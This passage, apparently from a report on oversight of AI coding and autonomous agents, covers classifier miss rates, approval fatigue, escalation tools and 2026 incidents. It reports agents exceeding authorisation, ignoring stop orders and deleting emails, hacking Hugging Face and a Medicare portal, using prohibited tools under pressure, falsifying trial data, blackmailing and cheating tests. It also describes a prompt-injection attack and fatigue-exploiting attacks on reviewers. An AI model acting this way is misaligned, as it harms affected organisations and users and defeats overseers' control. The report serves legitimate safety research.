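In the same article, Anthropic reports that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised, or about nine. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change may not mean that it can overwrite the project's history. Anthropic concluded that for someone who carefully approves every action, switching to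 auto mode is "arguably a regression". It later claimed that auto mode matches or beats manual review, but that comparison is with review by typical users.

Anthropic supports that claim with data from real sessions in May and June 2026. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the planted commands because users chose their own mode and an AI model graded the harm. Both percentages also depend on what the safety system flags. If it flags blocked attempts, for example, the auto mode total would include more harmless sessions, which would lower its percentage.

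### Independent evidence

The software developer Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he notes that it still missed 11% of the planted commands, and he asks for more independent confirmation that it resists prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 such attacks succeeded against its newest models in auto mode. Willison describes an attack that he thinks might succeed, in which a software package could tell the agent to fetch some files before running its tests, using a second package that secretly sends the user's data to the attacker. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent stress test using deliberately ambiguous tasks, found a considerably higher miss rate than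 Anthropic reported, particularly because auto mode left file edits unchecked.

The results of *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) are much more favorable to human review. Yan asked 113 people without professional software backgrounds to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. One group decided whether to approve each action, a second relied on automated review, and a third set standing rules in advance. Yan's figures imply that the first group blocked about 60% of the seven actions and the automated review about 54%. With so few participants, that difference could easily be chance.

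Yan's participants had several advantages over Anthropic's testers. They answered only 18 prompts and should have refused more than a third of them. They had also just practised judging similar actions. The automated review was a different system from auto mode, and the actions were everyday ones, such as sending messages and spending money. The two studies differ in too many ways to show which advantage mattered most, but together they suggest that people can review an agent's actions reasonably well when there are few of them and problems are common, neither of which is normally true of a long coding session.

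### From approving to monitoring

A user who stops approving individual commands may still supervise the agent by interrupting it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares Claude Code users by experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops), compared with 5% for new users.

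Anthropic sees this as a change in how users supervise the agent. New users check each action beforehand and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If experienced users had stopped paying attention, they would probably interrupt less.

However, the averages don't show that the people who approve automatically are the ones who interrupt. Some experienced users might switch off the prompts and leave the room, while others keep the prompts and interrupt often. Anthropic notes that experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which would need more human input anyway. The technology news site The Decoder reports in *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* that even experienced users leave more than 90% of the agent's steps uninterrupted. That figure has the same weakness as a high approval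 rate, because an agent that works well needs few interruptions.

In Anthropic's sample, users most often interrupted the agent to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), or because it was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Danger was not among the common reasons listed. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in a survey of 203 developers. In that survey, 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. Sixty-five percent had intervened because the agent misunderstood the task, compared with 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. The difference may only mean that risky commands are rarer than misunderstandings.

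Wu and colleagues also found no sign that developers who give agents more freedom make up for it in other ways. These developers were more likely to approve actions without close review, and no more likely to use safeguards such as restricting the agent's access. One would expect less close review from people who have switched to monitoring, so it doesn't count against them. The lack of extra safeguards is more worrying, as is the fact that only 20% of all respondents logged or audited their agents' actions. A developer who was away from the screen and kept no log would have trouble finding out what the agent had done.

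Developers who reviewed the agent's code carefully were not reliably more careful when approving its actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest. Reviewing the code cannot make up for these approvals, because an agent that reads a password file may leave no trace of it in the code.

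Developers who knew of the risks were not more careful either. Of those who knew of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% said they often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. This gives little reason to expect that another warning would make people more careful, though it doesn't show that knowing about incidents causes them to review less closely. The sample was also unrepresentative, and the answers were self-reported.

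This evidence suggests that many experienced users now monitor the agent, mainly to check that it is doing the right job. Monitoring works for mistakes they can undo, such as overcomplicated code. It protects much less against a command that deletes a database in two seconds, because the user can interrupt only after seeing what the agent has started.

### Why more prompts can make an agent less safe

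If a user's attention falls with each prompt, asking about everything leaves them less attentive when a dangerous command appears. Turan (2026) models this idea in *Oversight Has a Capacity*.

An automated guard gives each of 125 proposed actions a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions that score below a threshold run without review, and the rest go to a human reviewer. The reviewer's reliability r, the chance of stopping a dangerous action, depends on ℓ, the number of reviews so far:

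r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

The reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first C reviews, where C is the reviewer's capacity. After that, the share caught falls by two percentage points with each review, to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches 60% of dangerous actions at the 45th review and 20% from the 65th onwards. The formula has no term for rest, so the reviewer never recovers.

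A dangerous action can get through because the guard scores it too low for review, or because a tired reviewer approves it. Lowering the review threshold reduces the first kind of miss but increases the second. Lowering a high threshold is worthwhile because the reviewer is still fresh and many of the added actions are dangerous. Near the bottom of the scale, most of the added actions should be harmless. They arrive mixed in with the risky ones, so they tire the reviewer before some of the risky ones appear.

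| Reviewer's capacity (C) | Safest share of actions to review | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Even a reviewer with a capacity of 10 does best when reviewing about 80 of the 125 actions, because a tired reviewer still catches one dangerous action in five, and an unreviewed action is never caught.

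Attackers can exploit the same fatigue. In Turan's simulation, the attacker hides one malicious action behind a series of harmless ones. If the guard sends 88% of routine actions to a reviewer with a capacity of 25, the attack succeeds 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. If the guard sends 26%, the attack fails until there have been about 100 harmless actions.

The simulations used no human reviewers. Rules and a language model produced the risk scores. Turan labelled the 125 actions himself and chose the fatigue formula without fitting it to data on people. He labelled 83 of the actions as needing approval or blocking, a far higher share than in ordinary work. Turan acknowledges that reviewing only some actions caught the most because he assumed reviewers tire. If their reliability stayed at 50% regardless of the number of prompts, reviewing everything would always catch the most.

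Anthropic's test supports the downward slope, subject to the doubt about how its researchers timed the dangerous prompts. It doesn't support the starting point, because Turan's reviewer begins by catching everything, while Anthropic's testers began by catching about 17%.

Yan's experiment suggests that simply cutting the number of prompts can weaken oversight. Standing rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the people who set them blocked a share of overreaching actions about 20 percentage points lower than people who decided on each action individually. Most of their rules told the agent to ask, and when it did, they often said yes. The sessions were short, so there may have been little fatigue for the rules to relieve.

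### Two hundred commands

This simple example uses Anthropic's catch rates in place of Turan's assumed ones. Suppose an agent proposes 200 commands in a session, and four are dangerous, one in each block of 50. Suppose also, as a simplification, that the user has a 17% chance of catching the dangerous command in the first 50 prompts and a 5% chance of catching each later one.

If the agent asks about all 200 commands, the user catches 0.17 + 3 × 0.05 = 0.32 dangerous ones on average. Suppose instead that a filter makes the agent ask about only the 40 commands it rates riskiest and lets the rest run, and that these 40 include 3.6 of the four dangerous ones on average. The user never reaches the 50th prompt, so the catch rate stays at 0.17 and the user catches 3.6 × 0.17 = 0.61 dangerous commands on average.

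| | Ask about all 200 | Ask about the 40 riskiest |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous commands the user is asked about | 4 | 3.6 |
| Dangerous commands the user catches | 0.32 | 0.61 |
| Catch rate among those | 8% | 17% |
| Dangerous commands that run | 3.68 | 3.39 |

Asking less often nearly doubles the number of catches and spares the user 160 prompts. Even if only about 1.9 of the four dangerous commands were among the 40, the user would catch as many as when asked about everything. But the gain in catches depends on attention falling as prompts increase. If the user caught 17% of dangerous commands however many prompts they saw, asking about everything would result in 0.68 catches, slightly more than with the filter.

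In both cases, more than three of the four dangerous commands run, so the agent needs a second safeguard that doesn't rely on the user's attention. By Anthropic's figures, its classifier would stop on average 3.3 of the four if its miss rate is 17%, or 3.6 if it is 11%. It would also wrongly block about one of the 196 safe commands.

Having users review everything the classifier allows would add little. In the test with planted commands, people refused only six of the 116 that auto mode missed (about 5%), compared with 13.6% overall. The commands that got past the classifier seem to have been harder for people to spot too. Users' attention is probably more useful for a few decisions with serious consequences, and Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

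Auto mode became the default on Anthropic's individual and team plans in August 2026, and *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) describes a later version that starts in auto mode on every plan. Most users therefore now have to decide what the agent can reach when the classifier makes a mistake, rather than whether to read prompts or switch them off. Willison wants to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. A sandbox, an isolated area where the agent works, provides some of this protection, although Anthropic notes that users must configure it for each new capability and that tasks needing network access break the isolation. A user under a deadline may be tempted to skip that setup too, but they need to make the decision only once, before the work begins.

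## AI agents that have to ask for help themselves

A user who turns off a coding agent's permission prompts relies partly on the agent to stop when it reaches a decision it shouldn't make alone. An agent can stop because a fixed external rule forces it to, because it estimates that it may be wrong, or because it judges that its instructions conflict.

### How each trigger can fail

A fixed rule requires no judgement from the agent. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) proposes software that sits between agents and their tools, enforces limits on what the agents may do, and pauses at set checkpoints until a person responds. The limits therefore don't depend on the agent's self-restraint. But a rule covers only what its author foresaw. For example, a rule might stop any contract with an altered liability clause, but if a customer puts the same change in an appendix on service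 credits, the contract may go out unchecked.

A trigger based on uncertainty can cover cases nobody foresaw if the agent's confidence is accurate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that overconfident models make decisions they should escalate, while underconfident ones escalate decisions they could handle. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* proves that the extra loss from poor escalation decisions has an upper limit that depends on how inaccurate the agent's confidence is, and concludes that improving the confidence estimate matters more than refining the rule that uses it.

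An agent can be wrong even when it is highly confident. Suppose the contract agent compares a draft with an old version of the company's standard terms that someone left in its folder. The liability clause matches word for word, so the agent is 99% confident that the contract is acceptable. It is equally confident about hundreds of contracts that are acceptable. Escalating contracts below 75% or 95% confidence would miss the error, and a threshold above 99% would also send the lawyer all the good contracts. A fixed rule that checks the date of the standard terms would catch the error.

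To escalate a conflict, an agent has to notice it and then act on what it noticed. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested this in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* by removing information from software and database tasks or adding ambiguities and contradictions to them. One database question asked about schools in northern California but named southern ones. The researchers used an AI judge to classify the agents' failures. In 45% of one class of failures by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the model wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck, then submitted an answer anyway.

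### Guessing instead of asking

Each of the 300 tasks in HiL-Bench contained three to five gaps, most of which became apparent only after the agent had started work. One task, for example, required the agent to count "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The agent could ask a simulated colleague, a language model that supplied the missing fact if the question was specific enough.

Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts when it had all the information, and 39.3% when it had to ask for what was missing. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 fell from 86.0% to 17.3%. On the software tasks, all four models solved less than 10% when they had to ask.

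These results make the agents look more reluctant to ask than they were, because an agent had to resolve every gap to solve a task. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps in the database tasks. An agent with a 61% chance of asking about each of four gaps would ask about all four in only 14% of attempts. GPT-5.4 asked about 23% of the gaps. The researchers found that the GPT models usually acted on a wrong belief without detecting that anything was missing, which means a button for asking does little for them.

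### Pressure with no useful way to escalate

Deadlines and targets could push an agent to carry on even when it recognises a problem. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gave agents two tools for the same task, one safe and one that their instructions prohibited as harmful. The safe tool always returned an error. The 979 scenarios covered cybersecurity, biological and chemical security, and AI systems that copy themselves or acquire resources without permission.

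The researchers then sent up to 12 increasingly urgent messages. In scenarios with time pressure, the deadline shrank from more than six months to less than an hour. Financial pressure grew from a slight fall in revenue to near bankruptcy. Other scenarios used pressures such as scarce computing resources or the threat of replacement.

At the highest pressure, the models used the prohibited tool in 46.9% of scenarios on average, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro used it in 79.0%. Without pressure, OpenAI's o3 used it in about 2.2% of scenarios, but the much smaller Qwen 3 8B used it in 57.8%. When the researchers asked about the prohibited tools, the models almost always identified them as unsafe.

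Part of the increase may come from agents having more chances to misuse the tool. The high-pressure figure counts any use of the tool over up to 13 rounds, while the figure without pressure covers one round. An agent with a constant 5% chance of using the tool in each round would use it in about 49% of 13-round scenarios, even if the messages had no effect. But Sehwag and colleagues report that misuse often began as soon as they applied pressure, which suggests that the messages did have an effect.

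The agents had no effective way to escalate. They could give up, but then they only received a more urgent message, often from someone more senior.

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025, since updated with results from newer models) uses performance targets to put agents under pressure. In one of its 40 scenarios, an agent must invite at least 50 eligible patients to join a clinical trial, but only 30 qualify. One model dismissed the test results of 25 other patients as data errors and changed them, rather than invite only the 30 and miss the target.

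The share of runs with deliberate misconduct ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for xAI's Grok 4.20. GPT-5.5 broke the rules in 21.2% of runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 43.8%. AI models graded the runs, and no human verified the grades.

Every scenario had a target, so the study can't show how often the same agents would have broken the rules without one. It did compare an explicit order to reach the target with a softer statement that reaching it would be desirable. Across the 473 pairs of runs that the researchers could compare, agents broke the rules in 34% of runs with the order and 29% of runs with the softer statement. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) describes a low-pressure case in which an agent noticed that it could not complete its task within the rules and refused, but one case isn't enough to establish how often this happens.

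Li and colleagues also had the models judge their own runs afterwards. Models that had broken the rules recognised this in 247 of 298 cases (83%). They may not have noticed while working, because a request to judge a run draws attention to its ethics. But the result suggests that a company could have a separate copy of the model judge an action before it takes effect, much as a separate model checks commands in Claude Code's auto mode.

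The scenarios are artificial, and small changes to them can greatly change how the models behave. In two scenarios with nearly identical data analysis, the models manipulated results in 66.7% of runs when preparing a journal submission and in 4.5% when preparing a grant renewal. Li and colleagues therefore describe the benchmark as a stress test that cannot estimate how often agents misbehave at work.

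A model may also recognise that it is being tested. It might then behave better than it would in real use, or treat the situation as a game and behave worse. Claude Opus 4.7's perfect record would be less reassuring if the model had recognised the tests. Even if it had not, zero failures in 40 scenarios is compatible with a true failure rate of almost 9%.

### When an agent can hand over the task

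*Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with and without a way to request human help. The researchers took 102 software repair tasks that an agent could normally attempt and added faults, such as a folder the agent had no permission to change. Eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had up to 80 steps for each task.

For each run, the researchers identified the step at which the agent had seen enough to know that it needed outside help, which came after about 7.5 steps on average. Agents could already stop honestly by submitting their work as unverified. In half of the runs, the researchers also gave them a tool that ended the run and sent a person a ticket, with instructions on when to use it.

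| Tasks that needed outside help | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Agent saw enough evidence that it needed help | 98.6% | 99.1% |
| Further actions after that point, on average | 38.9 | 17.5 |
| Run ended within ten steps of that point | 20.3% | 45.7% |
| Agent continued until a limit ended the run | 34.0% | 6.7% |
| Agent made an unsafe request after that point | 3.89% | 0.68% |

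The agents nearly always had the evidence, so the tool mainly changed what they did with it. Every unsafe request that the researchers detected, such as an attempt to gain access the agent did not have, came after the evidence was sufficient, so stopping at that point would have prevented them all. However, the experiment can't separate the effect of the tool from the effect of the instructions that came with it.

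Some models rarely used the tool. Qwen3-Coder 30B, for example, sent a ticket in only 19.7% of the runs that needed help. Chen and colleagues gave this model software that watched for patterns that suggested it was blocked, such as a denied edit followed by a refused attempt to change the file's permissions. The software then reminded the agent to review what it could still do. In a separate set of tasks, this raised the share of blocked runs in which the agent escalated from 16.3% to 42.5%. The researchers fixed the fault whenever the agent escalated, and successful repairs rose from 7.6% to 21.8%. A fixed rule can therefore prompt an agent to use its own judgement, as well as override that judgement.

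The person who receives a ticket also needs to know what the agent has already done. An AI judge rated 74.1% of the tickets as giving enough information to act on. Nearly all described the fault and the help needed, but 35.7% didn't fully explain the agent's progress or what it had tested. A form with required fields for progress and tests would be a simple fix.

### Why a promised response may matter

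Wiser Human, an AI safety organisation, borrowed an idea from programmes that prevent employee misconduct. An employee tempted to misuse their access may not do so if they have another way to deal with the problem. Wiser Human tested the idea on ten models, using a scenario from Anthropic in which an agent can use blackmail to pursue its goal.

The agents resorted to blackmail in 38.7% of runs without any countermeasure and 0.85% with the most effective one. The countermeasures included escalation channels and compliance bulletins. Wiser Human does not say in its summary which of them produced the 0.85%, so the figure can't be credited to an escalation channel alone. The organisation chose the scenario partly for its simplicity, and a channel that prevents blackmail there may be less effective in a more complex workplace.

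An escalation channel could work by giving the agent a way to affect an outcome that it might otherwise try to change by breaking a rule. Suppose an agent discovers at four o'clock that its company will send customers a dangerously wrong instruction at five. If the agent writes to an address that somebody reads the next morning, the instruction still goes out. If the company guarantees to hold the instruction until an independent person has reviewed it, escalating can prevent that. The reviewer's independence matters too. Employees at Zillow had someone to complain to, but their managers were trying to buy more houses.

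*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) provides some indirect evidence. The researchers gave agents coding tasks in which the automated tests contradicted the written specification, so an agent could pass only by violating the specification. They told agents to stop and explain any faulty test, but an agent that did so still had to complete a fixed number of turns and received a message that its submission had failed. GPT-5 cheated to pass 54% of the tasks in one set. When the researchers let agents end the task by flagging it for a person, GPT-5's cheating rate fell to 9%. The rate for o3 fell from 49% to 12%, but Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less.

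The exact rates are uncertain because some of the benchmark's tasks are faulty. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), which reuses the benchmark, excludes 66 of the 348 tasks with contradictory tests because the benchmark's changes had broken their test files. Faulty tasks would affect the results both with and without the flag, so they are unlikely to explain a drop as large as GPT-5's.

The flag both gave agents a specific way to object and ensured that objecting had an effect. To test the promise of a response separately, researchers could give two groups of agents the same address and tell only one group that a message would pause the decision.

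A guaranteed pause also lets the agent delay a legitimate decision by raising false alarms. Wiser Human worries that future agents might escalate selectively, or discredit people who could later restrict their autonomy. The reviewer therefore needs the authority to end a pause quickly when the concern proves unfounded.

### Training agents to ask at the right rate

An agent trained to finish tasks may learn to treat asking for help as a failure. If it earns one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while a request for help earns nothing. Trinh and colleagues note that standard benchmarks give a lucky guess the same score as an answer the agent has checked with someone.

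Chen and colleagues attribute the agents' persistence to such training and link it to incidents such as the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face. They did not compare models trained with different rewards, so this explanation is an inference.

Trinh and colleagues did change the reward. They trained Qwen3 32B, a fairly small model, on 120 tasks. It gained 0.3 points for each question that addressed a real gap, lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and received up to one more point at the end, depending on the share of gaps it had found. On 30 new tasks in each field, the trained model asked better questions and solved more tasks. A model trained only on database tasks also improved on software tasks, and vice versa, which suggests that it learned something general about when to ask. But the same simulated colleague answered questions in training and testing, so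 some of the improvement may come from learning how to phrase questions for it.

The size of the penalty determines how readily the agent asks. Let p be the chance that a question addresses a real gap. Considering only the points for the question itself, asking pays if

0.3 × p > 0.1 × (1 − p)

which means whenever p is above 25%. In a task with four gaps, finding one also adds 0.25 points at the end, so asking pays above about 15%. That may be fine for a quick question to a colleague, but too eager for an agent that interrupts a lawyer. Raising the penalty to 0.55 would move the threshold to 50%.

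Asking for help too often is also a problem. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the escalation tool led GPT-5.6 Terra to hand over nine tasks without a repair, even though the fault would have cleared after two failed attempts.

To discourage both errors, Trinh and colleagues score agents on precision P, the share of questions that address a real gap, and recall R, the share of gaps the agent asks about. The combined score is

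Ask-F1 = 2 × P × R ÷ (P + R)

An agent that asks 50 questions and finds four out of five gaps has a recall of 80%. If only four of the questions are relevant, its precision is 8% and its score is 14.5%, so it can't earn a high score by asking about everything.

But the score weights the two errors equally. An agent with 90% precision and 50% recall scores 64%, the same as one with 50% precision and 90% recall, though the first misses half the gaps and the second misses a tenth. The second is probably safer for sending payments, even though half its questions are unnecessary, while the first would waste less of people's time if the job is formatting reports. A company would have to weight the errors by how much harm each does in its own work.

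The simulated colleague also never developed approval fatigue, as a person might. An agent trained with a fixed penalty for each question would ask its fortieth question of the day as readily as its first.

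## How warnings travelled in the agent incidents of 2026

If an agent neither asks for help nor stops at a limit, someone else has to notice what it has done and tell a person who can stop it. This took almost no time in one 2026 incident and nearly three months in another. A long delay doesn't prove that people avoided an escalation pathway, because for much of that time they may not have known anything was wrong.

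### A stop message and a stop control

In February, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, was trying out an AI agent called OpenClaw on her email. According to TechBriefly (2026), it had worked well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox. She then connected it to her larger main inbox and asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, adding, "don't action until I tell you to." OpenClaw started deleting emails anyway. Yue told it from her phone to stop, but it carried on until she ran to the computer, a Mac mini, "like I was defusing a bomb". She reported losing more than 200 emails.

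These details come from Yue's own posts on X. PoweredbyAI's *A Meta AI security researcher said an OpenClaw agent ran amok* (2026) notes that she included images of the stop messages that the agent ignored. The 23 February entry in AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* says more cautiously that the agent "reportedly tried to delete" her emails. Yue had little reason to invent a story that embarrassed her, but the exact number of emails and the time she took to stop the agent remain uncertain.

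Yue thought her main inbox might have been too large for the agent. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* describes the likely cause as context compaction, in which an agent compresses the record of a long session to make room for more. If the compressed record left out Yue's instruction to wait, the agent would have continued as though she had never told it to.

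Yue's instruction to wait and her later orders to stop were messages, which work only if the agent reads and obeys them. A stop control works without the agent's cooperation, for example by closing the program or cutting off its access to the mailbox. Yue could stop OpenClaw only at the computer itself. Claude Code's approval prompts are closer to a control, because the agent cannot run the command until the user answers.

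The distance to the control matters because agents work quickly. Suppose an agent deletes two emails a second. A user who needs a minute to reach her computer loses 120 emails, but only ten if a button on her phone cuts off the agent's access within five seconds. Yue noticed the problem, had full authority over the agent and decided at once to stop it, so a faster warning would have helped her less than a control on her phone.

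### Four signals before OpenAI recognised the Hugging Face attack

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

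OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August, describes three signals before the attack and one after it.

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | Who noticed or investigated | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An agent using a message board, and agents accessing the internet without permission | An internal team | None reported |
| 27 June | An alert about unusual network activity | On-call staff, who traced it to a hacking evaluation and found a message board | They advised that stopping the evaluation was not required |
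| 5 July | An alert after a shared software service failed | Incident responders, who found that agents had taken control of the service | They took it offline and revoked the agents' access; evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July, 12:03 UTC | An alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | Incident responders | They began stopping the evaluation at 17:37 UTC |

Hugging Face recognised the attack before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that the company had detected an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent system earlier that week. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer, to find out whether the intrusion had affected its own data.

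While investigating the alert of 19 July, which also did not concern Hugging Face, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. They contacted Hugging Face on 20 July and learned that it had already replaced two of those credentials in response to the attack. OpenAI then told Hugging Face that OpenAI's agents were probably responsible, and announced this on 21 July. Hugging Face might have worked this out anyway, because the address of an OpenAI server had appeared in its own investigation.

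Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI missed and failed to act on several signs. This is only partly fair for the 27 June alert. It reached people who investigated it and correctly identified the source, so nobody bypassed that part of the pathway, but they then gave advice that looks wrong in hindsight. OpenAI's report doesn't explain their reasoning or mention any deadline or commercial pressure.

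The report also does not make clear who had authority to stop the evaluation. Axios writes that the on-call staff "determined" that it could continue, while OpenAI writes that they "advised" this. If they only advised, someone else may have made the decision, or nobody may have made one. OpenAI now plans to clarify who can pause or end an agent's activity, which suggests that this was not clear enough in June.

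On-call staff knew about the message board on 27 June. Yet OpenAI acknowledges that when it repaired the service on 5 and 6 July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents were unaware of the board and of how important the agents' messages were. This is the clearest sign of a fault in escalation. The report doesn't show whether the staff tried to tell those leaders, or whether anyone discouraged them.

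Stopping the evaluation on 27 June might not have prevented the attack, because the agents that carried it out came from evaluations that began after the restart on 7 July. The restart may therefore have been the more important decision. Leaders who knew that agents had been coordinating for weeks might have kept the evaluations paused for longer.

From 11 to 19 July, the main fault was slow detection. OpenAI reports no alert about the attack during those eight days, so staff had nothing to pass on. Wijk and colleagues found that activity on the message board fell sharply after many agents' runs ended on 12 July. They don't know why those runs ended, so the fall isn't evidence that somebody used a stop control.

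Almost everything known about the alerts comes from OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the outside researchers to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues give the official scope as 26 June to 13 July, although nearly all the agent transcripts they read dated from 7 July or later. The researchers did not examine how OpenAI's staff investigated the alerts, so they cannot confirm who received them.

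OpenAI has since introduced a stricter rule for alerts from software that monitors agents' written reasoning and actions. The company aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and the person paged may end the experiment. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is also building a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody answers.

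On 27 June the evaluation continued because staff did not consider a halt necessary. Under the new rule, staff would have to halt the evaluation after a severe alert unless they could show that the alert was false.

After the alert on 19 July, OpenAI's staff took five hours and 34 minutes to begin stopping the evaluation. If the new rule had applied and they had met both 30-minute limits, they would have paused it by 13:03, before the agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords for internal systems, at 14:43. However, that alert came from a different monitoring tool, and OpenAI is still deciding which security signals will require escalation. Its plan gives no estimate of how many harmless experiments the rule would interrupt. If false alarms are frequent, staff may start dismissing them quickly to avoid a pause.

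OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI made this assessment after it knew what to look for.

### Eighty-three days to an Australian inbox

On 19 June, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending in an internal test. The agent saw non-public statistics and internal file names, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patients' records.

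Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses emails and text messages that the Australian government released on 23 November to reconstruct what followed. Times in the table are in Australian Eastern Standard Time.

| Stage | Start | End | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI had not found the breach | 19 June, about 4–5 am | 12 August at the latest | Up to 54 days |
| OpenAI knew but had not told the government | 12 August at the latest | 10 September, 2:42 am | At least 29 days |
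| OpenAI's email was unread | 10 September, 2:42 am | 11 September, 2:12 pm | 35.5 hours |
| Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, checked the warning | 11 September, 2:12 pm | 15 September, 6 pm, when it took the portal offline | About 4 days |

The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) dates the access to 18 June and the notice to 10 September, a gap of 84 days. The gap was 83 days on Australian time, because the agent entered the portal early on 19 June in Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States.

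The first stage was another case of slow detection. OpenAI found the breach only when it searched billions of past agent runs after the Hugging Face attack. Nothing published so far shows that anyone at OpenAI or Services Australia received an alert in June and ignored it.

The second stage differed because people at OpenAI knew about the breach and could have told the Australian government. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, explained the delay at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and had since learned that it is "better to inform even with partial information". He also called the company's response "not good enough".

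An early warning would have done little harm here, because Services Australia could check the weakness itself and only had to take a statistics portal offline. Wanting more facts is reasonable when a false report could cause alarm, but while OpenAI investigated, anyone else who found the weakness could still have exploited it.

A fixed time limit might have helped. In September, an employee in an Australian minister's office cited news reports that OpenAI would publicly disclose incidents within six business days if they were ready to disclose, or within 12 if they needed a minor investigation. A limit of 12 business days from 12 August would have expired on 28 August, 13 days before OpenAI sent its email.

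OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model, in early September, before it had notified Services Australia. The timing alone doesn't show that the launch caused the delay, although bad news then could have been commercially inconvenient. Kwon gave a different reason for the delay, and it isn't publicly known who at OpenAI decided to wait.

OpenAI sent the warning to a public address for reporting security problems. This was a legitimate route to Services Australia's cybersecurity team, but staff checked the inbox only once a day. The agency also had a security centre that operated around the clock. In ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese calls both the delay and the manner of the notification unacceptable.

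Services Australia then rated the impact as low, and the prime minister's office did not hear of the breach until 19 September, nine days after the email. That delay had less effect on the breach because the portal had been offline since 15 September. The low rating may have been right, since Albanese later called the breach minor, but it did not reflect the political importance of an AI agent breaking into a government system, something nobody had previously reported in Australia.

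Kwon agreed at the hearing that the breach might never have been discovered if OpenAI had not sent the email. An organisation affected by an agent may therefore depend entirely on the agent's developer for a warning. By the time of the hearing, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents in which its agents had taken unintended actions.

On 10 November, the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the breach. They include requiring companies to report harm caused by AI within a set time, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The government has not decided how long companies will have. A deadline that starts when a company discovers a breach would have shortened the 29 days OpenAI waited to report this one, but not the 54 days before OpenAI knew about it. Companies that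 report promptly can expect some protection from penalties, which makes speaking up less risky, as an airline's no-fault policy for go-arounds does.

### Decisions to pause or withhold a model

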